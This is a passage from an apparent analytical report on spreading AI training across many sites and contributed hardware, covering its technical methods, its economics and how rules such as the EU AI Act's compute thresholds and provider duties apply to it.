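Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four US regions: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is fairly easy to get from existing connections between data centres. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 24 gigabytes and an average fragment takes up one, so a fragment takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to cross a link.

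The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower, according to Douillard, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because anyone planning a large run with ordinary data parallelism would arrange more bandwidth first. The comparison with a single data centre is more informative, since it shows that the transfers could take place during the computation without slowing it much.

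Google hopes to use the method to collect spare computing capacity wherever it has some. In one experiment, four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model, and up to 12 others joined for part of the time. With all 12, the run took 62 per cent as long as without them. That is almost exactly the 62.5 per cent expected if joining caused no delay. Half the work would take 50 per cent of the original time at normal speed, and the other half would take 12.5 per cent at four times that speed.

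Different generations of TPU can also work together. In a test where some learners were much slower than others, the hardware did useful work only 84 per cent of the time when all learners waited for the slowest. Removing the wait raised this to 100 per cent but lowered the average text score from 54.4 to 51.4. With the short optional wait in step 3, the hardware still did useful work 100 per cent of the time, and the score rose to 55.3.

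Decoupled DiLoCo looks well suited to a sharing platform with scattered and unreliable machines, though a platform with many owners would also need checks like those in section 6. Google controlled every learner, and the syncer as described does not verify the weights it receives.

### Two sites 9,000 miles apart

In November 2026 the AI company Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometres) apart, connected at 25 gigabits per second. Bandwidth is a bigger problem than delay at that distance. Light takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, while the model's gradient, which is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, takes about 20 seconds to send.

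If the sites exchanged the full gradient after every step, each step would need almost seven minutes of computing to keep the exchange to 5 per cent of that time. A run over this link therefore has to send less data, send it less often or keep computing during the transfer. The sites are much farther apart than those in Google's run, but the model has less than half as many parameters as Covenant-72B.

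### Nine clusters in China

*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, China's National University of Defense Technology and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They report using it to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens in 33 days. That takes about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times as many as Covenant-72B.

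At its peak, the run used 10,112 AI chips in nine clusters. Their combined rated speed was about 3.3 EFLOPS, or 3,300 H100-equivalents, which is a fifth of Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B. The average speed over the 33 days works out at about 0.48 EFLOPS, or 15 per cent of that rated speed. Some clusters took part for only part of the run, so the chips ran at a higher percentage of their rated speed while they were working.

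Li, Chen and colleagues give two main reasons for using several clusters instead of one. The first is that smaller clusters need less networking equipment. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips need about 240 switches in total, while one cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 400. The second is that more than 98 per cent of jobs involving language models need fewer than 100 chips, so separate clusters can handle those jobs most of the time and work together for a very large run.

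In Di-PS, 16 ordinary servers each hold some of the model's layers, and another program coordinates them. Roughly every two hours, a cluster sends its weights to these servers, which calculate the pseudo-gradient, take an outer step and send back the result. The transfer is uncompressed, at 32 bits per weight, and comes to 400 gigabytes in each direction. The most common type of cluster in the run spent 195 seconds sending, 110 waiting for the outer step and 135 receiving, a total of 440 seconds, or about 6 per cent of two hours. That figure doesn't include any loss in how much the model learns from each token.

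Clusters can send their weights whenever they are ready, because they contain different chips and work at different speeds. The servers may wait briefly for others before they make the outer step. If new updates arrive at an average rate of λ per second and a cluster that just misses the step loses *C* seconds, the expected cost of waiting for τ seconds is:

- τ + *C* × e^(−λτ)

The first term is the time spent waiting, and the second is the expected loss from an update that arrives too late. The sum is smallest when τ = ln(*C*λ)/λ. Suppose an update arrives every minute on average and missing a step loses 245 seconds, the time for one outer step and one download. The best wait is then about 84 seconds. If nine clusters sent updates at even intervals over two hours, one would arrive every 13 minutes, and it would be better not to wait.

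Letting clusters update the model at different times can ruin it. In one test, a one-billion-parameter model failed to train properly with the simplest version of this approach. Di-PS discards any pseudo-gradient that is abnormally large compared with recent ones. With this check, training remained stable even when the clusters' speeds differed by up to 200 per cent.

Separating the clusters also kept failures from spreading. The nine clusters had 41 failures, 31 of them in one that had just opened. After each failure, the other eight clusters kept training, whereas in ordinary training any of these failures could have stopped all 10,000 chips.

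The finished model scored 81.4 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, between Llama 3.1 70B at 79.3 and Llama 3.1 405B at 84.4. The three models trained on different data, so this is weak evidence about the method. A smaller experiment compared training methods on the same 14-billion-parameter model, using 16 simulated clusters of eight GPUs each. Di-PS scored 76.1 on MMLU, compared with 77.1 for ordinary data parallelism and 73.4 for DiLoCo.

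The researchers describe their organisation as a large model-training provider with several clusters, and each cluster worked only on this run while it took part. They don't mention ordering compute through SCNet or any of the other national platforms covered in section 3. The run shows that Chinese clusters can work together on one model, but it can't be attributed to the platforms.

China Telecom has tested joint training over 120 kilometres with 1,024 GPUs, about a hundredth as many as Meta used. Light covers that distance in about 0.6 milliseconds, so the delay was closer to that between Meta's linked buildings than to that between Google's four regions.

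### Is CENI one giant computer?

CENI is a Chinese research network with 55,000 kilometres of fibre across 40 cities. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) relies on Chinese state media, which call the network the Future Network Test Facility. The network's director, Liu Yunjie (see also section 3), said that computing centres joined by it could work at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single centre. Gizmodo describes the resulting pool as about 2,000 kilometres wide.

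The 98 per cent figure is hard to interpret without the size of the model and the number of chips. In one demonstration, the network carried 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, two sites training a one-billion-parameter model with ten seconds of computation per step would spend less than 2 per cent of their time exchanging gradients, even with ordinary data parallelism. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange would take 16 seconds, and efficiency would fall below 40 per cent unless the steps were longer or the sites used one of the methods in section 5.

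Liu said that sending the same telescope data over the ordinary internet would take 699 days. That implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, far slower than the median Pluralis contributor's. The transfer over CENI shows that the network is fast, but not that anyone has used it to join sites for training.

CENI's length is even weaker evidence about training, because 55,000 kilometres is the total for all its cables. CENI can also run 4,096 experiments at once, so many projects normally share it. There is no sign that anyone ordered a joint training run on it through a national sharing platform.

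### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Epoch AI has calculated what it would take to spread a much larger run over a wide area without changing the training method. Its design has 23 data centres in the eastern half of the United States, near gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. The GPUs could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed, around 36,000 times as many as the Di-PS run.

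The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion work on each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would exchange gradients after every step over a ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long. Epoch AI works out the necessary bandwidth as follows:

1. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.
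2. The exchange should add no more than about 5 per cent, or 0.25 seconds.
3. Light needs 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through fibre.
4. At 16 bits per number, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A connection of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second carries it in 0.19 seconds, so the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds.

Six petabits per second is 15 times the capacity that Microsoft advertises for its network. Epoch AI estimates that a network with this capacity would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. That would be a minor expense for a company that builds all the sites itself, since the data centres would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

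The batch size is uncertain because Epoch AI extrapolates it from much smaller models, and DeepSeek-V3 never used more than 63 million tokens per batch. If the largest useful batch were half as big as Epoch AI expects, each step would last 2.4 seconds and the same exchange would add about 9 per cent. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the speed of light limits by how much.

Epoch AI still expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Using several sites adds long links that can fail and complicates the software that saves, schedules and synchronises the work. It also requires permits and skilled workers in many places. A single site is safer if training methods change, because it can run any method designed for scattered sites as well as new methods that might need constant communication within one site. Some developers are already planning for larger sites. The data-centre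 company Crusoe says its 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could expand to 10 gigawatts.

Electricity is the main reason to spread a training run across sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build power lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site, and to link sites when that is no longer enough. For runs above 10 gigawatts, it expects a network of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

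## Could a sharing platform assemble enough hardware for the largest runs?

A sharing platform probably could not assemble enough hardware for the largest runs this decade. The training methods might work at that scale, but the platform would have to persuade owners to contribute hundreds of thousands of chips that they could rent out instead. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, and most figures published since then suggest that pooling is further behind than it appeared at the time.

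### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about the engineering. INTELLECT-1 reduced its communication only by having sites take 100 inner steps between exchanges and send each number in 8 bits. If they had used 4 bits and sent only a quarter of the entries, the same links could have supported a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so such a run would use 64 times as many FLOP. Training during the exchanges would allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the compute. The total would be 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B has since compressed its updates much further.

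Epoch AI is more doubtful about the hardware. The largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest training runs overall, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. Templar, the largest active network it found, was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for the largest runs overall.

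If both rates continued, pooled training would gain a factor of four each year. After *t* years, the gap would be:

- 1,000 ÷ 4^*t*

A 1,000-fold gap that shrinks fourfold each year closes after ln(1,000)/ln(4) ≈ 5 years. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which fits a starting gap of about 2,000-fold and puts the crossover in mid-2031.

Growth of 20-fold a year is much easier to sustain from a tiny base. Covenant-72B used the equivalent of about 360 H100s at a time. If growth continued at that rate and runs stayed the same length, a run would need 7,200 after one year, 144,000 after two, and 2.9 million after three, about twice as many as the largest data centre has today.

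To estimate how much computing power a network might assemble, Epoch AI looked at two that had already attracted a lot of hardware. One was Folding@home, the volunteer project from section 1, which reached 2.43 EFLOPS at its peak. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4's generation of models but only a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's. This estimate is generous because the volunteers' machines didn't have to exchange data with each other, and Long notes that the network's normal capacity was much lower than its peak.

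The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That would be enough to build a one-gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train a model, so the comparison only shows how much investment a digital currency can attract. Long makes a bolder comparison based on electricity. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But AI hardware costs far more per watt than mining hardware. At $30 billion per gigawatt, 17 gigawatts would cost about $500 billion, so the amount miners have spent is the better guide.

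Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that pooled runs could grow between 50- and 5,000-fold, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. That duration looks too long, because pooled runs growing 20-fold a year would reach those limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Growth of fourfold a year would take three to six years, so Epoch AI seems to have used the rate at which the gap narrows instead of the rate at which pooled runs grow. With the shorter times, the fast growth would end while the largest runs were still 20 to 160 times bigger than pooled ones.

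### What has changed since December 2025

| | Epoch AI's figures, December 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Still 5 × 10^26, but newer models probably used more than 10^27 |
| Largest pooled run | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP (Consilience) | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Covenant-72B) |
| Largest data centre | About 300,000 H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 |
| World stock of AI chips | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | Perhaps 39 million running |

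Pooled runs have not kept up their 20-fold growth. Starting from Consilience, that rate would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used a twelfth of that, less than twice as much as Consilience. One year is too short to establish a trend, and a single large run could restore the earlier rate, but there is no sign of such a run yet. The September run listed in Pluralis' *What is Agora?* trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Pluralis describes it as a systems test, and it used only a fifth as much compute as the May run.

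The gap between Covenant-72B and the largest runs is harder to measure, because developers of the newest models don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run. It used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, so on published figures the gap hasn't widened. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

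The 300-fold difference in speed probably understates the gap, because the figure for Templar looks at least ten times too high (section 6). Comparing hardware avoids that problem. The largest data centre is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates its total capacity at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about 4,100 times the most that Covenant-72B used at once. Colossus 2 has several users, so its largest single job may use much less than that.

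Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) cites Epoch AI's growth rates as evidence that pooled training will catch up and that only the date is uncertain. Epoch AI doubted that networks could find enough hardware to sustain those rates. The article also describes Pluralis-8B as running on thousands of GPUs, but the public contributed only 330 machines in all.

Running for longer would help only a little. Epoch AI finds that training for more than about nine months doesn't make economic sense. Covenant-72B seems to have taken about three months, so the same machines could have done roughly three times as much computation in nine.

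### Are there enough chips in the world?

There are easily enough AI chips for the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if buyers take three months to install a chip, or about 12 million if they take six. Cumulative sales had tripled in a year, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring them to around 60 million by the end of that year.

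Data centres offer a rough check on that. The five largest have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts between them, so at the same ratio they would have about 17 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the 86 sites it covered in September held about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. If that share still holds, about 39 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide. The true number may be lower, because Epoch AI has added sites since September, which may have raised its share, and because older sites have slower chips.

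According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, these estimates cover dedicated AI chips from five large designers and ignore retired chips. Most could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the H100-equivalents elsewhere in this report use 16-bit speed, but the two methods give similar results for most chips. The estimates also leave out gaming cards, which would add little per machine (section 4).

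A run the size of Grok 4 would take about 190,000 H100s for 100 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed. At Pluralis-8B's lower efficiency, it would take about 300,000, less than 1 per cent of 39 million. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take ten times as many.

Most of the world's AI chips belong to companies with little reason to contribute them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If their share hasn't changed, everyone else has about 11 million H100-equivalents. A pooled training run as large as Grok 4's would need nearly 3 per cent of those, and one ten times as large would need more than a quarter.

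Many of those 11 million chips are already in use. Five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and other companies use the rest for recommending videos, generating images, running open models and other work. The leading developers' share may also grow. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

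### What an owner gains by contributing

An owner who rents out a cluster knows the price in advance, while one who contributes it to a pooled run may receive a digital currency, a share in a future model, or nothing.

Suppose an H100 in an ordinary cluster costs $2.06 an hour, the average on SF Compute's home page in May. Avraham and colleagues measured Pluralis-8B's efficiency at 63 per cent of an ordinary cluster's, so a buyer who wants the most training per dollar should pay at most 63 per cent as much for a pooled chip:

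- $2.06 × 0.63 = $1.30

A pooled chip-hour has to cost at least 37 per cent less than the market price to break even. An owner who can rent out the same chip for $2.06 an hour would lose 76 cents an hour by accepting $1.30.

The real discount probably has to be larger, because the 63 per cent leaves out some losses (sections 5 and 6).

| What the calculation includes | Output relative to a cluster | Break-even price per H100-hour |
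|---|---|---|
| Steady pace of Pluralis-8B | 63% | $1.30 |
| Average over all 40 days | 54% | $1.11 |
| Steady pace, plus 1.5 times as many FLOP for an equally good model | 42% | $0.87 |

The last row is only an illustration, because it uses Epoch AI's estimate for DiLoCo at eight sites and Pluralis used a different method.

Pooling is more attractive for someone with a gaming PC. An RTX 4090 has about 0.17 times the speed of an H100, so its break-even price is about 22 cents an hour. It draws up to 450 watts, so its electricity costs up to about 7 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with an idle card could therefore accept much less than 22 cents and still make a profit. Pooling makes most sense for hardware that would earn little elsewhere, which mostly excludes the clusters that could make a run very large.

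Bittensor rewarded Covenant-72B's contributors in its currency, TAO. Fortune (2025) compares Bittensor to Bitcoin mining, with hardware owners competing to do AI computations instead of processing transactions. The smallest machine allowed in the Covenant run had eight B200s, which are about as fast as 18 H100s. Renting out that machine at SF Compute's May price for the 91 days the run probably took would have brought in about $81,000.

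An owner paid the same amount in TAO would also have had to worry about the currency and the people behind it. In April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending its payments and selling tokens to put pressure on it. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, and that TAO fell 15 per cent after the announcement. An owner holding $81,000 in TAO would have lost about $12,000 from that fall alone.

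A share in the model is riskier still, because it pays nothing until the model is finished and has paying customers. A run the size of Grok 4 would take about 460 million H100-hours in an ordinary cluster, or 740 million at 63 per cent efficiency. At $2.06 an hour, contributors would give up about $1.5 billion in rent, and they would need to expect more than that from their shares to make up for the risk.

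Long argues that the cost of training matters less than the quality of the result. Customers move to the best model, so a network that trained it could recover a high cost from very many users. Smaller runs could build up the network first by producing useful specialised models. This could work if contributors believed that the network would eventually overtake the large companies, but they would have to keep contributing for years while one company had thousands of times as much hardware at a single site.

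Some owners will contribute for other reasons, such as curiosity, a place on a public ranking or a wish to see open models succeed. Pluralis turned away far more machines than it accepted, so volunteers can easily supply enough hardware for a small run. Their contributions take time to build up, though. An early snapshot of Avraham and colleagues' dashboard for the run shows Pluralis itself supplying 92 per cent of the computing speed.

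Contributed machines aren't always ones that would otherwise have been idle. Pluralis says its runs include machines from large cloud providers and from small operators on GPU marketplaces. A contributor who rents a GPU to lend it to a pooled run takes it away from another customer.

### Are 95 per cent of GPUs idle?

TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* claims that vast numbers of chips are unused. If that were true, their owners could contribute them without losing any rental income. The article recommends networks that connect GPU owners with people who need GPUs as the remedy, and its author works for one such network, io.net.

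The 5 per cent figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud bills. It is the average GPU utilisation across clusters that companies were renting from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These clusters were groups of servers managed with Kubernetes (section 2), which may be very small and may lack the fast network of a training cluster. Cast AI took the measurements before the companies switched on its automation, so the sample consists of businesses that had become interested in a tool for cutting waste. The figure is therefore weak evidence of utilisation at the large sites where AI developers train their models.

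An average of 5 per cent can also include GPUs that are switched on but idle most of the time. A GPU that answers customers' questions may be busy for three minutes in every hour, but it has to keep its model in memory and respond whenever a question arrives. Cast AI found that utilisation varied widely during the day, which suggests that companies rent enough capacity for their busiest hours.

The usual remedy for underused GPUs is to put several models on each one. ALLEN Digital, an online education company, ran seven models on GPUs that sat idle most of the time between students' questions. It let the models share GPUs, moved to smaller servers and used some cheaper, interruptible machines, which together cut its costs by more than 70 per cent. A company that does this rents fewer GPUs. The cloud provider can rent the others to someone else, so nobody needs to lend them to a training run.

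Few of the idle moments would be useful for training a large model. A machine that joins an Agora run spends nearly seven hours catching up before it contributes, so it can't use the gaps between questions. Some of the GPUs in Cast AI's data are T4s, which have 16 gigabytes of memory, below Pluralis's minimum of 24.

Clusters better suited to training seem to be busier. Cast AI describes one with 136 H200s that sustained 49 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI reports that the large data centres it tracks typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. Idle chips still draw some power, so power use doesn't measure work directly, but nearly idle data centres would draw much less.

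TechRadar's article makes a better argument about training clusters, which a company may use intensively for a few weeks and then leave idle until its next run. These clusters have the right chips, memory and network, and they may be free for long enough. But their owners can also easily sell the idle time on a marketplace such as SF Compute's.

Chips can sit idle even during a shortage. Laurent Gil, co-founder of Cast AI, says companies keep GPUs they hardly use because new ones take a long time to arrive and the companies fear they won't get capacity back if they give it up. This worsens the shortage and pushes up prices. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of reserved H200s by 15 per cent. Higher prices increase the cost of leaving a chip idle, but they also make renting it out more attractive than contributing it.

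### Scarce power, older chips and lighter communication

Electricity is the best reason to think pooling could still grow very large. A new connection of more than 200 megawatts can take over four and a half years (section 7), while small sites and homes are already connected. Long suggests placing computers near cheap power sources too small for a large data centre, such as generators that burn landfill gas, or using surplus renewable power. Spreading chips over many places would also avoid the cost of cooling, which Long puts at about 40 per cent of a data centre's operating expenses.

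For consumer hardware, lower efficiency cancels out much of this advantage. An RTX 4090 draws about 2.6 kilowatts for each PFLOPS of rated speed. An H100 draws 0.7, or about 1.4 with the rest of the data centre included, which Epoch AI estimates doubles the power. The RTX 4090 needs nearly twice as much electricity, even before counting the rest of the PC or the work lost in pooling. Small sites with modern AI chips would avoid this problem, but their owners could also rent the chips out.

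The shortage of power has not stopped single sites from growing. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. A company that runs out of power in one place can link several of its own sites.

Older chips could become a large source of hardware if they lost most of their rental value when newer ones appeared. An owner with no paying customers would accept almost any reward that covered the electricity. So far, the shortage has kept older chips valuable. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet it became much more expensive to rent in 2026 (section 2). SpaceX committed all of its older Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to a deal with Anthropic rather than to a shared run (section 2).

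If the supply of new chips eventually grows faster than demand, rents would fall. A pool could then attract whole clusters with a reward below the old market price, but ordinary clusters would become cheaper too, so the 37 per cent discount would still apply.

Training methods will probably need less communication in future, which removes one obstacle for networks with many owners but also helps their largest competitors. Google DeepMind (2026) hopes to gather spare capacity with Decoupled DiLoCo (section 7), and it can do so with hardware Google already owns, without paying strangers or checking their work.

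Pooled runs could still become much more useful without catching up with the largest runs. Researchers in fields such as biology and materials science may want specialised models that need far less computing than the largest general ones. A network that matched Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days could do about 40 times as much computing as was used to train Covenant-72B. That was enough to train some of the best models of 2023 and 2024, and with newer training methods it would now produce a better one.

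## Why does the difference matter to regulators?

A pooled run can raise questions for regulators even if it is smaller than the largest training runs. Covenant-72B is already large enough to fall under the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on a model's provider. When many contributors train a model together, it is less obvious who the provider is.

### Why rules count FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give practical reasons for using training compute in rules. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also have to plan their hardware in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, since a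 model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train might only be able to transcribe speech.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train the most advanced models, even if they spread the work over several sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which of their customers rent a lot of compute.

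Matching does little to change this, because every rental has a customer, a seller and a bill. The example SF Compute order in section 2, for 128 H100s over 30 days, would provide about 10^23 FLOP at 30 per cent of peak speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a hundred times as much compute and cost about $37 million at the same price. Few customers place orders that large, so a duty to identify customers, like the one banks have, would affect few people if it applied only to the largest runs.

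The duty to check customers would fall on different parties depending on the platform. SF Compute controls the machines and handles the payment, so it could check customers itself. On NVIDIA's Compute MatchMake, the customer signs a contract with a cloud company, so that company is better placed than NVIDIA to do the check.

### Who is in charge of a pooled run?

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of pooling that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several sites, as Meta and Google do. Decentralised training uses machines contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. Distributed training poses little difficulty for regulators because they still have one company to deal with.

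A training run on contributed machines may not produce a bill. Someone who lends a GPU they already own isn't buying compute, so no seller has a reason to ask who they are. If the contributor rents the GPU, the cloud company can identify them but sees only one small part of the run.

A network could also, in principle, have no operator. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer designs in which the machines coordinate themselves and check each other's work. There would be no obvious way to shut down a training run on such a network, which worries people who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model. But when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, no training network had become fully decentralised.

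An organization also had some control over each of the two permissionless runs in section 6. Covenant AI changed the training schedule partway through its run. Pluralis could have ended its run by refusing to renew the contributors' passes or switching off its own machines. Stopping Covenant AI would still have left every participant with a complete copy of the model, whereas at Pluralis only the company could have assembled one.

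### Covenant-72B under the EU AI Act

The EU has two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act itself presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm on a large scale.

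Covenant-72B was trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is nearly five times the first threshold and about 1/21 of the second. It generates text and handles a wide range of tasks, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. Consilience is also above the first threshold, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it. The first threshold is only a guide, so a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

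Spreading the work over many machines doesn't change how the Commission counts compute. When developers combine or average separately trained weights, it counts the compute behind all of them toward the upper threshold. An average place in the Covenant-72B run contributed only about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, but the threshold applies to the total. The guidelines don't cover updates that are received but never used, about three in ten for this run. Including them would raise the total to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, still far below 10^25.

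Organisers can estimate the total compute from the hardware used or from the model's design, and the estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. Using the design suits a pooled run better because it doesn't require records from every contributor.

#### Who is the provider?

The provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the model is free, as long as it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading the model to a public site for download in the EU is enough to put it on the market.

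The Commission says that when a group has different people or organisations develop a model for it, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the group itself may be. For Covenant-72B, the provider is therefore probably Covenant AI, which organised the run and released the model. The people who supplied the chips did not release it under their own names, so they probably aren't providers. A website that only hosts the files isn't a provider either.

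This interpretation isn't settled law, because the guidelines aren't binding and call for case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. The guidelines also offer little help with a network that has no coordinator and no legal entity behind it. A company that built a chatbot on a model trained by such a network and sold it in the EU could still have duties for the chatbot, but the Commission might find nobody to hold responsible for the model.

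Someone who trains Covenant-72B further could become a provider too. The usual test is whether the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute, which here is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than INTELLECT-1 used in total, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. Covenant AI's own work on the chatbot version counts as part of the same model.

#### Which duties apply?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties and the exemptions for open-source models. The table shows how they apply to Covenant-72B and to a hypothetical pooled model above the upper threshold.

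| Duty | Covenant-72B | Pooled model above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Not if open-source | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Not if open-source | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Not if open-source | Yes |
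| Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

Covenant-72B probably qualifies as open-source, since anyone may use it. The licence must also allow people to change and redistribute the model, and its weights and basic information about its design and use must be public. Providers lose the exemption if they charge for the model. The Commission's examples of charging all concern what users give in return for access, so rewarding contributors with a digital currency probably doesn't count as charging.

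A model kept inside the network with paid access, as Pluralis proposes (section 6), would not qualify, because its weights would never be public. If such a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and went on sale in the EU, its provider would have all the ordinary duties.

Covenant AI should be able to write the summary of training data, because it chose the data and assigned text to each participant. Writing the summary would be harder if contributors trained on private data that never left their machines. Kryś and colleagues see access to such data as one of the main attractions of decentralised training.

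Above 10^25 FLOP, the security duty would be the most awkward to meet. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when the main pretraining run starts, so the provider would have to protect the weights and the hardware during training. In a run like Covenant's, strangers would hold both. The provider would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would pass the threshold, and it could learn this before training starts. Organisers who don't know how many people will join can't predict their total compute as well as a company with its own cluster, but under the guidelines all providers should track their compute as they go.

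These duties have applied since August 2025. Covenant-72B came out in 2026, so it doesn't get the extension to August 2027 that older models have. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small start-up could be fined up to €15 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the changes mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring.

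The upper threshold may still change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can raise it without the full legislative process. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026, even though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. A higher threshold would leave pooled runs even further below it.

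### Does pooled training weaken these rules?

Kryś and colleagues think it could. They point out that training methods now need far less communication, that start-ups have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, and that investors had put around $145 million into such companies by mid-2025. They expect this to give more people access to capable models. They also worry that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see its full size.

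Heim and Pilz consider such fears overstated. A very large run needs so many chips that its owners would be easy to identify even if the sites were scattered, and new fibre links between sites would require visible construction. Sharing information between cloud companies would help identify runs that use several of them.

This argument is convincing for the largest runs, which remain at least 1,000 times bigger than Covenant-72B. The $145 million is also small compared with the roughly $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. But the argument is weaker for smaller models. Epoch AI points out that if regulators rely on watching large data centres, pooled training limits how small a model they can control. At present that limit is around Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule that depended on detecting every run above 10^23 FLOP would already miss some. A threshold of 10^25 would still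 leave a wide margin, since the Covenant network would need more than five years to reach it at its original pace.

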